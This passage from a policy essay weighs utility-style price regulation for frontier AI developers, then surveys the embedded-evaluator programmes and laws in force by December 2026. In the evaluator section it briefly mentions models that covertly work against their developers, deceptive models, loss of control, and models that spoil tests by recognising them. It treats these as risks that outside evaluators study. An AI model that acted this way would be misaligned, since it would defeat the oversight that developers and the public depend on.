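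However, the fee may be the smaller part of the cost. If evaluators needed six weeks before a release, the delay would cost the developer $180 million, which the surcharge would not cover, so the developer would still press for a short evaluation. If evaluators worked alongside staff during training, the wait would be shorter, and they could also see problems that arise before release.

American gas companies with surcharges spent more on new pipes but no more on operations and maintenance. A developer might similarly concentrate on whatever the law listed as an evaluation and neglect everything else. It could also charge customers twice for its safety researchers by assigning them to help the evaluators. Ofgem's use-it-or-lose-it allowance would suit security better, because nobody can specify that work five years ahead.

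A surcharge could also make evaluators more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. A regulator could collect the money from developers and choose the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator risked losing a contract by publishing bad news.

### Comparing three developers

Suppose there are three such developers, A, B and C, and the regulator sets each one's safety allowance at the average of what the other two spend. Each starts by spending $600 million a year. If C cuts its spending to $500 million, its allowance stays at $600 million and it gains $100 million a year. The allowances of A and B fall to $550 million, so each loses $50 million a year unless it cuts too. If both match C, nobody gains, and all three do a sixth less safety work.

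The rule would also discourage developers from sharing what they learn, as yardstick competition does with any research. If A found a cheaper way to catch deceptive models, it would lose the saving once B and C copied the method. A would therefore profit from keeping the method secret, even though the public would benefit if all three developers used it.

Three companies are also too few for a statistical comparison, and their work differs more than that of electricity distributors. A developer that sells agents able to run code on their own needs different safety work from one that sells a chatbot.

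The regulator would do better to leave safety costs out of the yardstick and compare how well the developers do their safety work, as INPO does for American nuclear plants. Evaluators would need the same access to every developer.

### Where the comparison with utilities fails

A price cap suits a product that changes slowly. OpenAI's token price fell 87.5% within a year, from $10 to $1.25. With no inflation and an X of 7.5%, the highest figure the Treasury suggested for BT, a cap would have allowed $9.25 and had no effect. A regulator could reset the cap every few months, but that would be close to cost-of-service regulation.

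There is also no stable unit to price. Unlike a kilowatt-hour, a token changes from one year to the next. If a new model's tokens cost an eighth as much but it uses ten times as many to reason through a question, the answer costs 25% more. The answer may also be much better, and the regulator would have to decide how much better.

The people at risk from a frontier AI developer are often not its customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not harmed as a buyer of OpenAI's services. Ofgem values power cuts by estimating what they cost the people who have them, but a regulator could learn little from a survey of AI users about the value of preventing an attack on somebody else. The closest example among utilities is sewage in English rivers, where the price control also worked poorly until somebody recorded the spills.

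Losses could also exceed what the company is worth. Suppose the invented developer's shares are worth $50 billion, and a disaster would wipe them out and cost the public $1 trillion. Cutting safety spending by $100 million a year benefits shareholders unless it raises the yearly chance of the disaster by more than one in 500. The public loses on balance once the added chance exceeds one in 10,000. Between those two figures, the cut is profitable but harmful, and no fine can change that, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, as with PG&E's wildfires. The problem would be smaller if AI developers had to help pay for one another's damages, as nuclear reactor owners do.

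A safety surcharge also works for utilities because their customers cannot switch suppliers. A regulated developer that raised its prices by 6% might lose customers to a foreign company or a free open model. Goldstein and Salib argue that a frontier company can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that open models cannot yet do. The regulated developer could therefore pass on its safety costs only while it stayed well ahead, and it might be tempted to hurry to keep that lead. Narechania and Sitaraman's emphasis on the cloud suggests a partial solution, because rules for cloud companies could also cover open and foreign models that run on those companies' computers, but not models that people run on their own machines or in another country.

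Goldstein and Salib conclude that market power is the wrong problem to focus on, because the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over AI systems, fall on society at large. They favour regulating those risks directly. The utility record supports direct regulation, since independently checked legal limits protected drinking water better than any price formula did. But a price rule, if there were one, would still determine who paid for the safety work and whether cutting it was profitable.

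### What binds developers in December 2026

Developers' main commitment so far is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei and Altman both promised this in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" and said METR would publish its risk assessments. Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio are also evaluators.

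OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' announcements.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
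| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants, by contrast, stay all year and work for the regulator.

Access is the main point of dispute. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI redacts confidential information before publication, and Mother Jones reports that the company can withhold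 material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It gives assessors access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than California's auditors looked at when they checked PG&E's written inspection programme. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

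Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its report will be able to tell a clean result from a restricted search. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. A claim such as "our monitors cover all internal use of this model" is easier to check than an overall safety score, and harder for a model to spoil by recognising a test.

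None of this came from a law that required audits. Both companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its programme supports that commitment. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not require audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

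The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For the invented company, the maximum fine would be $300 million, less than the $500 million it could save over five years by cutting safety staff. The power to test and withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent, since the Commission can use it before an accident and withdrawal would cost the developer its sales.
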